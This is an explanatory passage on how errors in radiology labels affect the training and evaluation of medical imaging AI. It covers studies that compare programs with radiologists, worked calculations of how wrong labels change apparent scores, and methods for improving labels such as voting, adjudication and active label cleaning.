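The difference in critical errors is unlikely to be due to chance. The three most senior radiologists later reviewed every case that anyone had flagged as critical and kept only the errors that a majority confirmed. This lowered both rates but left a similar gap between them.

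Sharma and colleagues note that about 15 percent of the original reports contained at least one error, and write that this "ultimately limits the model performance". They may be right, but their study doesn't establish it. The model's drafts were still worse than the originals, so it had not reached any limit set by errors in its training reports. Its weaknesses may have other causes, such as the way it processes images. To separate the causes, the researchers would have to train the same model on corrected reports and see whether the gap closed.

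One possible explanation for the omissions follows from the label equation. If radiologists mention a finding in only 40 percent of the reports on patients who have it, the most likely report leaves it out. A model that always writes the most likely report would then omit the finding every time, just as the invented model missed every thin rim, while radiologists omit it 60 percent of the time. The study did not test this explanation, and a model may also omit findings because it failed to detect them.

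Disagreement between the reviewers makes small differences hard to interpret. For more than 80 percent of the faulty sentences and omissions, only one of the three reviewers flagged the problem. The reviewers may also have missed some of the same faint abnormalities as the original radiologist and the model, in which case the true error rates of both are higher.

The gap was wider for another report-writing model. According to the developer's *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), radiologists at three institutions found drafts from an earlier version of the model clinically acceptable in 65.4 percent of evaluations, compared with 79.6 percent for reports written by radiologists.

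### Autonomous AI against routine reports

Some programs do a simpler task and appear to beat routine reports by a wide margin. In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), Plesner, Müller and colleagues tested a commercial program on the chest radiographs of 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. Three chest radiologists read the images to provide the reference standard. The program flagged 99.1 percent of the abnormal radiographs, while the original reports had described an abnormality in 72.3 percent.

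The program cleared only 120 of the 429 normal radiographs, a specificity of 28.0 percent, and flagged the other 309 as possibly abnormal. The radiology reports had a specificity of 91.8 percent, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*. The program was meant to find radiographs that were safe to report as normal without a radiologist, so its developers set the threshold solely to avoid misses. Plesner and colleagues say it is not meaningful to compare its accuracy with that of radiologists, who could also find nearly everything if they were willing to raise that many false alarms.

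The results look very different when measured by overall accuracy. The program was right for roughly 79 percent of the patients, and the reports were right for roughly 78 percent. Calling every radiograph abnormal would have scored 72 percent, the share of patients who had an abnormality.

The 72.3 percent figure also makes the reports look worse than they were. Of the 299 abnormal radiographs that the reports missed, 190 showed only findings of little importance, which these hospitals did not routinely report. For critical abnormalities, the reports had a sensitivity of 93.5 percent, compared with 99.8 percent for the program. The study is good evidence that software can act as a cautious filter, but it only weakly supports the idea that the program had learned to read radiographs better than the people who write the reports.

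Later studies clarified the trade-off. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* found in 2024 that a program with an adjustable threshold could identify half of the normal radiographs while remaining very sensitive to urgent findings. In another 2024 study, described in RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-Rays*, a program missed critical findings no more often than radiologists did. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a review from January 2026, reports that programs had an average sensitivity of 97.8 percent and cleared an average of 42.3 percent of radiographs without a radiologist, though this share depends heavily on how many of the patients are healthy.

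### The newest comparisons with CT as the standard

A program that beats a human reader on both sensitivity and specificity must be doing more than applying a different threshold. Damar and Yaman compared a program with an emergency physician, using CT as the reference standard. The program found 90.8 percent of the pneumothoraces on the radiographs, while the physician found 50.8 percent, and the program's specificity was also higher, at 99.8 percent. The program found 63.3 percent of the nodules, compared with the physician's 32.7 percent, with no significant loss of specificity.

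The physician was not a radiologist, though, and had no access to the patients' symptoms or earlier images. The result shows that the radiographs contained information this physician had not used, but it is weaker evidence that a model can be more accurate than its training labels. Those labels may have come from radiologists or from CT, so a model could outperform this physician and still be no more accurate than its labels.

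*Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application* (Niehoff, Kalaitzidis and colleagues, 2023) compared a program with the written reports on 499 radiographs. Two radiologists agreed on the reference standard, using CT scans and further radiographs. The program found 83 percent of lung lesions, compared with 52 percent for the reports. It also made more false detections, so part of its advantage may again come from the threshold.

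Radiologists did better than AI programs in a study of CT scans published in June 2026, *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists*. Two radiologists found 90.4 and 94.3 percent of the 353 nodules and masses that an expert reference standard identified in 102 patients. Two commercial programs found 80.2 and 89.2 percent, and produced more false positives per scan. The radiologists had most trouble with faint, hazy nodules, while the programs did poorly on large masses, nodules near the centre of the chest and patients with many nodules. The programs evidently had weaknesses of their own and did not just reproduce those of these radiologists.

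Reviews find similarly mixed results. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, from April 2026, includes a comparison in which the AI had higher sensitivity than 10 radiologists (87 versus 76 percent) but lower specificity (70 versus 82 percent). *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, another 2026 review, rates the evidence on AI working alone as weak for fractures and chest radiographs. In the fracture study that used CT as its reference standard, the radiologist did better than the AI.

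Researchers could directly test whether a model can be more accurate than its training labels by scoring both on the same patients against a standard independent of both. The tissue experiment did this with artificial errors, and the network was far more accurate than its labels. For routine radiology reports, the comparisons between programs and readers do not show how much of any advantage comes from better labels, a different threshold or weaker human readers.

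## What wrong labels do to test scores

Test labels often come from the same reports and software as training labels. A model that learns to give the right answer despite mistakes in its training labels can therefore be marked wrong because the test labels contain similar mistakes. Suppose the invented hospital uses its 1,000 labelled radiographs as a test set. On average, the labels are positive for 67.1 of the 100 patients who have a pneumothorax and for 27.3 of the 900 who do not.

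### The score of a perfect model

A perfect model marks the 100 patients with a pneumothorax as positive and everyone else as negative. Of the 94.4 cases labeled positive, it marks 67.1 as positive. The other 27.3 patients have no pneumothorax, so the model correctly marks them negative, but the test counts them as misses. Its apparent sensitivity is therefore 67.1 out of 94.4, or 71 percent.

Of the 905.6 negative labels, 32.9 are wrong because the patient has a pneumothorax. The model's correct answers for those patients count as false alarms, so its apparent specificity is 872.7 out of 905.6, or 96 percent. In total, its answers differ from 60.2 labels, so its apparent accuracy is 94 percent.

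These figures follow a general rule. A perfect model's apparent sensitivity equals the share of positive labels that are right, and its apparent specificity equals the share of negative labels that are right. Let π be the prevalence, and let m and f again be the shares of diseased and healthy patients with a wrong label:

apparent sensitivity = π(1 − m) / [π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f]

apparent specificity = (1 − π)(1 − f) / [(1 − π)(1 − f) + πm]

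Both formulas include the prevalence, so the measurement ceiling would differ at a hospital with a different prevalence, even with the same radiologists and software. If the labels matched the reports exactly, the perfect model's measured sensitivity would be 87.5 percent. The software's mistakes, most of them false positives, lower it by another 16 percentage points.

### How a worse model can score higher

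A model that repeats the errors in the labels can score above this ceiling. The table compares the perfect model with two others. The first, described earlier, misses all 40 pneumothoraces with a thin rim of air and makes no other mistakes. The second reproduces every label, including the wrong ones.

| Model | True accuracy | Accuracy against the labels | True sensitivity | Sensitivity against the labels |
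|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100 percent | 94 percent | 100 percent | 71 percent |
| Misses every thin rim | 96 percent | 96 percent | 60 percent | 60 percent |
| Copies every label | 94 percent | 100 percent | 67 percent | 100 percent |

Accuracy against the labels ranks the three models in reverse order. The model that misses every thin rim scores higher than the perfect one because the labels also omit most thin rims. Sensitivity against the labels ranks those two correctly.

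Wrong labels can also reverse the ranking of two models whose mistakes are unrelated to the labels' mistakes. Suppose model A finds 90 of the pneumothoraces and raises 15 false alarms, while model B finds 80 and raises 10. A makes 25 mistakes and B makes 30, but when scored against the labels, A gets 92.2 percent and B gets 92.4. The labels are wrong for about a third of the diseased patients, so each extra pneumothorax a model finds adds only 0.34 of a mark on average, while each false alarm it avoids adds 0.94. A larger test set would not correct this bias, because it comes from the labels rather than chance. The bias also favours the wrong model for most medical purposes, since missing a pneumothorax is usually worse than raising a false alarm.

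### Independent and shared mistakes

Wrong labels can lower or raise a model's test score, depending mainly on whether the model and the labels are wrong on the same cases. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) gives an example with 1,000 cases, 100 of them positive. The classifier is right for 80 percent of the positives and 80 percent of the negatives, and the reference labels are right for 90 percent of each.

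If the mistakes are independent, the classifier and the reference are both right in 72 percent of cases and both wrong in 2 percent, so they agree in 74 percent. If the classifier is also wrong wherever the reference is wrong, they are both right in 80 percent and both wrong in 10 percent, so they agree in 90 percent.

| | True value | Apparent value, independent mistakes | Apparent value, shared mistakes |
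|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80 percent | 74 percent | 90 percent |
| Sensitivity | 80 percent | 50 percent | 94 percent |
| Specificity | 80 percent | 79 percent | 89 percent |

A useless classifier can appear accurate if it makes the same mistakes as the reference it is tested against. Foody also considers a classifier that is right half the time, like a coin toss, and a reference that is wrong in 30 percent of cases, all of which the classifier gets wrong too. The two would agree in 80 percent of cases.

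Mistakes in the reference test can leave some measures of a new test's accuracy unchanged if the two tests' mistakes are independent. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* includes a hypothetical example in which the reference test misses half the infections but never gives a false positive. Every patient the reference test labels positive is infected, so a new test that detects 80 percent of infections still appears to detect 80 percent if its mistakes are independent of the reference test's. If the two tests tend to detect the same infections, with a correlation of 0.4, the apparent figure rises to 96 percent.

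Medical AI can easily share mistakes with its reference standard, because both often depend on the same image. Alkhattab and Bokhary examined 44 studies of dental AI. In 34 of them, the reference standard was a human reading of the image the program had received, or its origin was unclear. One family of commercial programs had a sensitivity of 92.3 percent in a study where two people read the same radiographs to provide the reference standard, and 47.9 percent in a study that used three-dimensional scans instead. The studies also differed in size and in their patients, so the reference standard may not explain the whole difference. Still, a lesion that does not show on the radiograph can lower the measured sensitivity only in the second study.

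Shared mistakes can also exaggerate how much AI helps people. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) reports a test in which 51 high-school students looked for arthritis on 50 knee radiographs, with and without an AI program. The program had learned from labels in the same public collection that supplied the test labels. Measured against those labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4 percent without the program to 65.3 percent with it. A separate panel of one radiologist and two trainees judged 23 of the images too uncertain to classify. On the other 27, the students' accuracy rose from 78.4 to 80.8 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

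One would expect this if the program and the collection shared mistakes, but it is weak evidence that they did. Dropping nearly half the images makes any real benefit harder to detect, and the panel members often disagreed with one another. They also tended to give higher grades than those in the collection, which may reflect a different standard rather than better judgement.

If a developer knows how often the reference is wrong, and the mistakes are independent, simple formulas can recover the true scores. But *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* found that these formulas performed poorly when the mistakes were shared, and the extent of sharing cannot be determined from the test scores alone. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (Olayinka, 2026) shows how much such assumptions can matter. A program and five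 human readers had each classified 1,144 spots on breast cancer slides, and their raw agreement was about 55 percent. Estimates of how often the program would agree with a new reader ranged from 41 to 65 percent, depending on the model's assumptions.

The clearest evidence on how often wrong labels change the ranking of real models comes from ordinary photographs. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a paper on models that write code, summarises 2021 work by Northcutt and colleagues, in which correcting the labels of two full photograph collections did not change the rankings. When the researchers gave more weight to the photographs that had been wrongly labelled, a smaller network overtook a larger one, because the larger network had learned more of the labels' systematic mistakes.

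Developers can accidentally raise the share of wrong labels in a test set when they collect hard cases. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, examined 1,892 photographs that 66 classifiers all got wrong. The original label was wrong for 61 percent of those that could be checked, compared with 11.1 percent of the whole collection. On part of a published benchmark of hard photographs, correcting the labels moved each of the top ten models by at most two places in the ranking. The effect may be larger in medicine, where labels are often wrong in more systematic ways. A hospital that builds a difficult test set from cases its program got wrong should expect many of them to be mislabelled.

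### Language-model labels and rare diseases

Testing an image-reading program on routine examinations requires a label for each examination, and a language model can extract the labels cheaply from the written reports. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated how the language model's mistakes affect the program's score. They created 10,000 artificial cases and set the share with the disease at 10, 30, 70 or 90 percent. They then varied the language model's sensitivity and specificity between 90 and 100 percent and used its labels to score an image-reading program.

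If 10 percent of 10,000 patients have the disease, 1,000 have it and 9,000 do not. A language model with a specificity of 90 percent wrongly labels 900 of the healthy patients positive. Even if it labels all 1,000 diseased patients correctly, only 1,000 of its 1,900 positive labels are right, so a perfect program tested against these labels appears to have a sensitivity of 53 percent. (The paper's abstract pairs the 53 percent with a specificity of 95 percent, but the calculation then gives 69 percent.) The program's apparent specificity stays above 98 percent throughout, because the language model misses few cases compared with its thousands of correct negative labels.

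The table gives a perfect program's apparent sensitivity when the language model misses no disease. The top row applies the same formula to a disease rarer than any in the simulation.

| Prevalence | Label specificity 99 percent | Label specificity 95 percent | Label specificity 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 50 percent | 17 percent | 9 percent |
| 10 percent | 92 percent | 69 percent | 53 percent |
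| 30 percent | 98 percent | 90 percent | 81 percent |

Wrong labels lower a program's apparent sensitivity most when the disease is rare because, as in the invented hospital, there are so many healthy patients to mislabel as sick. When nearly everyone has the disease, sick patients mislabeled as healthy lower its apparent specificity instead. At a prevalence of 90 percent, if the language model assigning the labels misses 10 percent of the cases, a perfect program's apparent specificity falls to 53 percent.

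Chavoshi and colleagues also simulated a program with a true sensitivity and specificity of 95 percent. At a prevalence of 10 percent, once the labels' specificity fell below 95 percent, the program's apparent sensitivity was always lower than its true sensitivity, even when its mistakes overlapped with the labels' mistakes as favourably as possible. For labelling rare findings, they recommend writing instructions that keep the language model from marking a finding as present too readily, even if it then misses some cases.

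The simulation treats the language model's reading as the only source of error, so it leaves out whatever the radiologist missed or did not mention. Its random trials also assume that the program and the language model make independent mistakes. Independence is more plausible here than when a radiologist supplies the labels, because the program uses only the image and the language model uses only the text. But both may still make mistakes on faint abnormalities, which radiologists tend to describe vaguely.

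### Showing that a model is better than its graders

Even without knowing the true answers, researchers can under certain conditions show that a model is better than the readers who labelled its test set, by comparing those readers with one another. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) proves an upper limit on the readers' average accuracy and a lower limit on the model's. If the model's lower limit is above the readers' upper limit, the model is more accurate than the average reader.

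The readers' limit follows from how often they agree. Two readers agree whenever both are right. The proof assumes that if one reader is right, the other is at least as likely to be right as usual, which is reasonable if some images are easier than others. The chance that both are right is then at least the product of their accuracies. Two readers who are each right 90 percent of the time must therefore agree on at least 81 percent of images. Turned around, this gives:

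average accuracy of the readers ≤ √(average agreement between readers)

The average covers every pairing, including each reader with themselves, which counts as full agreement. Suppose three radiologists read the same images, and any two of them agree on 80 percent. Three of the nine pairings match a radiologist with themselves, so the average agreement is (3 × 1 + 6 × 0.8) / 9, or 0.867. The square root is 0.931, so the radiologists' average accuracy is at most 93.1 percent.

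The model's agreement with the radiologists' majority vote is a lower limit on its accuracy. This also assumes that where the majority is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right answer as to repeat the mistake. If so, a model that agrees with the majority on 95 percent of images is right on at least 95 percent, and is more accurate than the average radiologist.

Agreement rates are measured on a limited number of images, so the proof includes a margin for chance. With these numbers, a hospital would need roughly 12,000 images, each read by all three radiologists, to be 95 percent confident of the result. Xu and colleagues applied the method to language tasks. In one, which involved judging whether one sentence follows from another, the people who labelled the test set were right at most 90.4 percent of the time, and one model agreed with their combined labels on 91.9 percent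 of 10,000 examples. They report more than 99.9 percent confidence that the model was better than the average person, but they calculated this using an estimate of 87.9 percent instead of 90.4 percent. The lower estimate leaves out each person's agreement with themselves. With the proven limit of 90.4 percent, the same method gives only about 70 percent confidence.

Shared blind spots do not break the limit on the readers. They make the readers agree more often, which raises the limit and makes it harder for a model to beat. The danger is on the model's side, because a model trained on similar readers' labels may repeat the majority's mistakes. Suppose the three radiologists read 100 images with these results:

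- All three are right on 64 images.
- Exactly one is wrong on 15.
- Exactly two are wrong on 15.
- All three are wrong on 6.

If the mistakes are spread evenly among them, each pair still agrees on 80 images, the average radiologist is right on 79, and the majority is wrong on 21. A model that makes the same 21 mistakes and five more agrees with the majority on 95 images but is right on only 74. By this method, the model would count as better than the average radiologist, even though it is right on five fewer images.

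Xu and colleagues checked their assumptions on computer-generated pictures in which people had to name the most common colour or shape, and the assumptions held. This is little reassurance about radiology, because those pictures had known answers and neither model had learned from the annotators' labels. Xu and colleagues recommend checking the assumptions for each new task on a small number of cases with independently known answers. The method compares the model only with the average reader, so a model could pass and still be worse than the best radiologist or the panel's combined vote.

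### Scores by how far experts agree

Disagreement between experts can also hide a model's weaknesses. If three of five radiologists call a heart enlarged and two call it normal, a sixth radiologist of similar training has about a 60 percent chance of agreeing with the majority, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. On a test made up of such cases, good and bad readers will get similar scores.

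In *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty* (January 2026), Elangovan, Xu and colleagues propose reporting results separately for cases with different levels of expert agreement. They calculate that an expert who agrees with the majority 60 percent of the time has almost no chance of scoring 80 or more on 100 cases, while one who agrees 90 percent of the time is almost certain to. They therefore recommend the breakdown whenever an overall score falls below 80 percent.

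They tried this on the 500 examinations in the Stanford test set. The labels came from the votes of five radiologists. The table compares the F1 scores of three other radiologists with those of Gemini 3, a general-purpose model from Google.

| Finding | Votes for the majority answer | Examinations | Radiologists | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 3 of 5 | 142 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Enlarged heart | 4 of 5 | 196 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
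| Enlarged heart | 5 of 5 | 162 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Enlarged heart | All cases | 500 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Medical devices | 3 of 5 | 50 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Medical devices | 4 of 5 | 105 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Medical devices | 5 of 5 | 345 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Medical devices | All cases | 500 | 0.93 | 0.78 |

For enlarged hearts, the overall scores suggest that the model is about as good as the radiologists, but where all five experts agreed, its score is half of theirs. That gap is less certain than it looks, because only six of the 162 hearts in that group were enlarged. The model found four of them and raised about 13 false alarms, so its accuracy was 91 percent, compared with the radiologists' 98. The result for devices is better supported, because about 158 images in the full-agreement group show one. The overall scores already showed a gap for devices, and the breakdown shows that it was largest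 on the clearest cases.

The 80 percent threshold is a rule of thumb, and part of the argument for it is wrong. Elangovan and colleagues write that someone guessing at random on 30 yes-or-no cases has a 2 percent chance of scoring at least 80 percent. The actual chance is about 0.07 percent, and 2 percent is the chance of scoring at least 70 percent. Whether a program meets the threshold also depends on the measure used. In the invented hospital, a program that called every radiograph normal would have an accuracy of about 91 percent against the labels, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would never break down the results.

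Five radiologists can also agree and be wrong. If a model finds a nodule they all overlooked, it will be marked wrong on a case treated as certain. The breakdown is useful for checking whether a model fails on images that experts find clear, but it cannot show whether the model is better than experts on the images they find hard, because the majority vote is least reliable there.

### Scoring drafted reports

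For models that write whole reports, the reference standard is often the radiologist's original report, and the score measures how closely the draft resembles it. Older metrics count shared words and phrases. Newer ones extract the findings from each text and compare them, or have a language model compare the texts. With all of these metrics, errors in the original report can distort the score. If the radiologist missed a small pneumothorax, a draft that also omits it loses no points, while one that mentions it may lose points for inventing a finding. This is one reason to have radiologists judge drafts directly, as in the evaluation of MAIRA-X, but that is too slow for routine use.

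*RadRef* (Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues, November 2026) presented a metric that scores a draft report against the image, without needing an original report. One AI model estimates the probability that each of 69 findings is present on the radiograph. It answers two opposite questions about each finding, such as whether there is a pneumothorax and whether the chest is free of one, so that a tendency to say yes cancels out. A second image model writes five free-form descriptions of the radiograph, and the metric raises the probability of findings that these descriptions mention often. A language model then classifies each finding as asserted, denied or not mentioned in the draft.

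A draft earns credit for asserting a finding only if the finding's estimated probability is above 75 percent, and for denying one only if it is below 25 percent. Assertions and denials that don't meet these limits lose marks. Findings more relevant to the reason for the examination count for more. The program then divides the total by the most credit available for that radiograph, so omitting a visible finding lowers the score without a separate penalty.

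Schwartz and colleagues tested the metric on 50 chest examinations, each with four alternative reports in which six radiologists had counted the errors. For each pair of reports on the same radiograph, they checked whether the metric gave the higher score to the one with fewer errors. A random choice would be right half the time.

| Metric | Needs the original report | All errors | Omissions | False findings |
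|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRIMSON | Yes | 76.9 percent | 68.7 percent | 77.7 percent |
| GREEN | Yes | 73.9 percent | 68.5 percent | 71.4 percent |
| RadRef | No | 73.1 percent | 70.2 percent | 69.8 percent |
| RadFact | Yes | 72.6 percent | 55.8 percent | 76.9 percent |
| BLEU-4, which counts shared phrases | Yes | 45.1 percent | 49.1 percent | 42.2 percent |

RadRef comes close to the best metrics without using the original report, but these percentages leave out ties, and it scored the two reports differently in only 61.8 percent of pairs. If each tie counts as half right, its agreement with the radiologists falls to 64.3 percent. The alternative reports were also real reports on other patients, not AI drafts.

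A second test used 100 other radiographs, each with its original report and an AI draft. Two radiologists marked the errors in both texts without knowing the metrics' scores. RadRef ranked the original and the draft in the same order as the radiologists for 63 percent of the radiographs. A metric that treats the original as the correct answer cannot make this comparison. For omissions, the correlation between RadRef's rankings and the radiologists' was 0.295, not far below the 0.386 between the two radiologists. But RadRef did no better than chance at ranking the AI drafts by their false findings, while CRIMSON agreed with each radiologist about 76 percent of the time.

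RadRef can catch an omission that the draft and the original report share, but only if its image models detect the missing finding. Models trained on reports that often omit the same findings may miss them too. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have trained on data from the Boston collection that supplied the test images. When a different image model estimated the probabilities, agreement on all errors fell from 73.1 to 68.6 percent.

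## How to make labels better than the routine record

A dataset depends less on one radiologist's report if several radiologists read each image. Suppose three of them independently read the invented hospital's 1,000 radiographs, each with a sensitivity of 70 percent and a specificity of 99 percent, almost the same as the original reports. The developer could label an image "present" when at least two of the three see a pneumothorax, or when any one of them does:

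sensitivity of a majority vote = 0.70³ + 3 × 0.70² × 0.30 = 78.4 percent

sensitivity of "any reader" = 1 − 0.30³ = 97.3 percent

The "any reader" rule finds nearly all the disease but triples the false positives, to about 3 percent of healthy patients. A majority vote almost eliminates false positives but misses more than a fifth of the disease.

Both calculations assume that every pneumothorax is equally hard to see. The third column of the table is for the earlier case, in which 40 of the 100 pneumothoraces have only a thin rim of air. Each reader sees a quarter of those 40 and all of the other 60.

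| Rule | Found out of 100, all equally hard | Found out of 100, thin rims harder | False alarms out of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 70 | 70 | 9 |
| Majority of three | 78.4 | 66.3 | 0.3 |
| Any of three | 97.3 | 83.1 | 26.7 |

For thin rims, the majority vote is less sensitive than a single reader. If most radiologists miss a certain kind of case, a vote usually overrules the one who saw it. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* also warns that majority votes may miss difficult but critical findings.

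### Letting the readers discuss it

In adjudication, the readers see one another's answers and try to resolve their differences. *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and colleagues, 2021) compared adjudication with voting, using 1,100 chest radiographs from five Indian hospitals. Two separate panels, each with three American-certified radiologists, read every image. The members of each panel then commented anonymously online for up to two rounds, so each panel produced as many as nine readings per image.

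The team had no CT scans to establish the correct answers, so it measured how well the two panels agreed with each other. The scores below range from 0 (no agreement beyond chance) to 1 (perfect agreement).

| Finding | One reader from each panel | Majority vote | Any reader | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
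| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Fluid in the lung tissue | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Airspace opacity | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

The best rule depends on why readers disagree. Readers overlook fractures but nearly always accept one when a colleague points it out, so discussion adds little to the "any reader" rule, which costs a third as much. Discussion helped most with fluid in the lung tissue, because readers disagree about where to draw the line between normal and abnormal. For nodules, Duggan and colleagues suggest that another type of scan may be necessary.

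Discussion resolved 88 percent of disagreements within two rounds, but agreement within a panel is only weak evidence that the panel is right. For every finding except fractures, the second panel still called 25 to 66 more images positive than the first after discussion. In one case, some readers saw a pneumothorax at the top of the left lung, and the two panels reached opposite conclusions after discussing it.

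### Which radiologists get a vote

Most test sets are labelled by only one panel, so they don't show how another panel would have voted. Abdalla and Fine (2023), in *Hurdles to Artificial Intelligence Deployment*, simulated other panels using the 500 examinations in the Stanford test set. Eight radiologists had labelled each examination, and the official label was the majority vote of five chosen at random. There are 56 ways to choose five people from eight, so the same readings can produce up to 56 different sets of "correct" answers.

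For pneumonia and consolidation, the majority label depended heavily on who voted. Agreement was above 90 percent for pneumothorax and medical devices, according to *CheXpert chest radiograph test annotations (8 radiologists, 500 images, 14 classes)* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and Ko, 2019). The pneumothorax figure may be high partly because some images were easy to recognize as having none. The simulation drew panels of five from the same eight people, so any two panels shared at least two members, and it probably understates how much the labels depend on who votes.

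A developer could therefore get a higher or lower score on pneumonia without changing the model. Abdalla and Fine recommend publishing a measure of label noise with each dataset and, where appropriate, using "soft" labels, such as 0.6 when three of five readers see the finding.

Soft labels also help in training. Suppose each reader would call a certain shadow "present" 70 percent of the time. A majority of three readers would do so 78 percent of the time, and a majority of nine 90 percent. A model trained on majority votes learns those higher numbers and becomes overconfident about the shadow. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) proves a version of this for a simple mathematical model of labelling. It also shows that if the training method describes the readers correctly, learning from every vote makes much better use of additional readers than learning from the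 majority. If the method describes them wrongly, that advantage can disappear, and the majority vote is safer. Publishing every vote lets developers use either approach.

### The 2026 RSNA benchmark

The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) handled disagreement differently, leaving out most of the disputed images. *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* describes how the team started with 13,735 examinations and picked 1,000 that covered all 12 findings.

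Seventeen specialist chest radiologists from 10 institutions in four countries, each limited to 300 examinations, then checked the labels that language models had suggested. Three of them looked at each image and chose "agree all", "agree mostly" or "disagree", without seeing their colleagues' answers. An image passed if at least two of the three chose "agree all", and only 381 images passed. The team kept 200 of those, giving priority to rarer findings and to images with several findings. It released 100 and held back the other 100 so that RSNA can test models on them.

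The dataset took 3,000 expert readings to produce 200 labelled images, or 15 for each image kept. Its labels are probably much more reliable than ordinary report labels, and it also records whether two or all three radiologists agreed. But the selection removed many of the images on which experts differ, so a model may score higher on the benchmark than it would on ordinary films with the same findings. Every image also has at least one abnormality, so the benchmark cannot be used to measure how often a model raises a false alarm on a normal chest.

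The radiologists saw the suggested labels before giving their own opinion. This saves time and can remind readers of findings that are easy to overlook, but it may also lead them to accept doubtful suggestions. The team had no comparison group that labelled the same images from scratch.

### Estimating each reader's mistakes

A vote counts every reader equally, even if one of them often reports pneumothoraces that aren't there. Suppose 10 percent of patients have the disease and readers A and B both have a sensitivity of 70 percent, but A's specificity is 99 percent and B's is 90 percent. The chance of disease is 72 percent if A says "present" and B says "absent", but 19 percent if they swap answers.

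Researchers seldom know these error rates in advance, but they can estimate them from the pattern of labels. Tanno, Saeedi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion*, train an image model and a description of every reader together. With only two possible answers, their description amounts to the label equation from earlier, with a separate miss rate m and false-positive rate f for each reader r:

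probability that reader r writes "present" = η(x) × (1 − mᵣ) + (1 − η(x)) × fᵣ

Nearly perfect readers could have produced the same labels as poor readers if the image model's disease probabilities were different. The method penalizes high estimates of reader accuracy, so training finds the highest error rates that still fit the labels. Tanno and colleagues prove that this recovers the true error rates if the model fits the label frequencies exactly and if, averaged over the readers, the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one.

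The first test of the new method used small photographs labeled by four simulated annotators, who were right 45 percent of the time on average. With a single label per photograph, ordinary training reached 36 percent accuracy and the new method reached 78 percent. The second test used 240,000 heart ultrasound images that people of varying experience had sorted into six views. The method distinguished the experts from the two non-experts and identified a pair of views that even experts confused.

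This method takes almost no extra expert time, as long as someone recorded who supplied each label. Its weak point is the assumption that a reader's mistakes don't depend on the image. Tanno and colleagues acknowledge that most disagreements concern difficult cases. The ultrasound test could not show much about how the method handles difficult cases, because its correct answers came only from images on which the three most experienced people agreed. If every reader tends to miss thin rims of air, the labels give the method no evidence that those patients are ill.

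### Sending the likeliest mistakes to experts first

When 6 percent of labels are wrong, an expert who rechecks images at random spends 94 percent of the time confirming correct labels. Active label cleaning uses a model to choose the order. Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2022), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, rank each image by this score:

priority = disagreement between the label and the model − the model's own uncertainty

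The disagreement is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the existing label. The uncertainty is the entropy of the prediction, which is highest when the model considers both answers equally likely. For images labelled "absent", the scores work out like this:

| Model's probability of disease | Disagreement | Uncertainty | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 3.00 | 0.20 | 2.80 |
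| 60 percent | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| 5 percent | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.15 |

The experts start with labels that look clearly wrong. Each image goes to one expert after another until one answer has the most votes. Ambiguous images come later because they may need many opinions. The developer can retrain the model on the corrected labels during this process.

The team tested this on 26,684 chest radiographs from the NIH collection. Radiologists had already relabelled these images for signs of pneumonia, so the team treated their labels as correct. By that standard, about 12.7 percent of the starting labels were wrong. Relabelling images in the model's order raised the share of correct labels to 90 percent with a third as many new readings as a random order would need. Across all the experiments, which also covered ordinary photographs, the model's order reduced the number of new labels needed by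 at most a factor of four.

The chest result is less impressive than it sounds because more than 87 percent of the labels were correct at the start. It also came from a simulation, and the simulated experts never made a mistake on an image classed as easy. The team left the uncertainty term out of the chest experiment because it made little difference there.

A model can also learn the mistakes it is supposed to find. If the invented hospital's labels are "present" for only a quarter of the thin rims, a well-trained model gives every thin rim about a 25 percent probability of being labeled "present". The correct "present" labels then look more suspicious than the wrong "absent" ones, so experts review the correct labels first. Bernhardt and colleagues acknowledge that consistent errors may escape detection. Comparing two sources of labels, as researchers did when they used GPT-5.4 to clean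 CT-RATE, can expose some of these errors, but only if the sources contain different mistakes.

### CT scans, biopsies and follow-up

Other tests can reveal disease that nobody sees in a radiograph, however many people read it. A CT scan can show a pneumothorax that isn't visible on the radiograph, a biopsy can establish whether a nodule is cancer, and months of follow-up can show whether it grows. These tests cost more, and some carry risks, so researchers generally have to use the results of tests that doctors ordered for other reasons.

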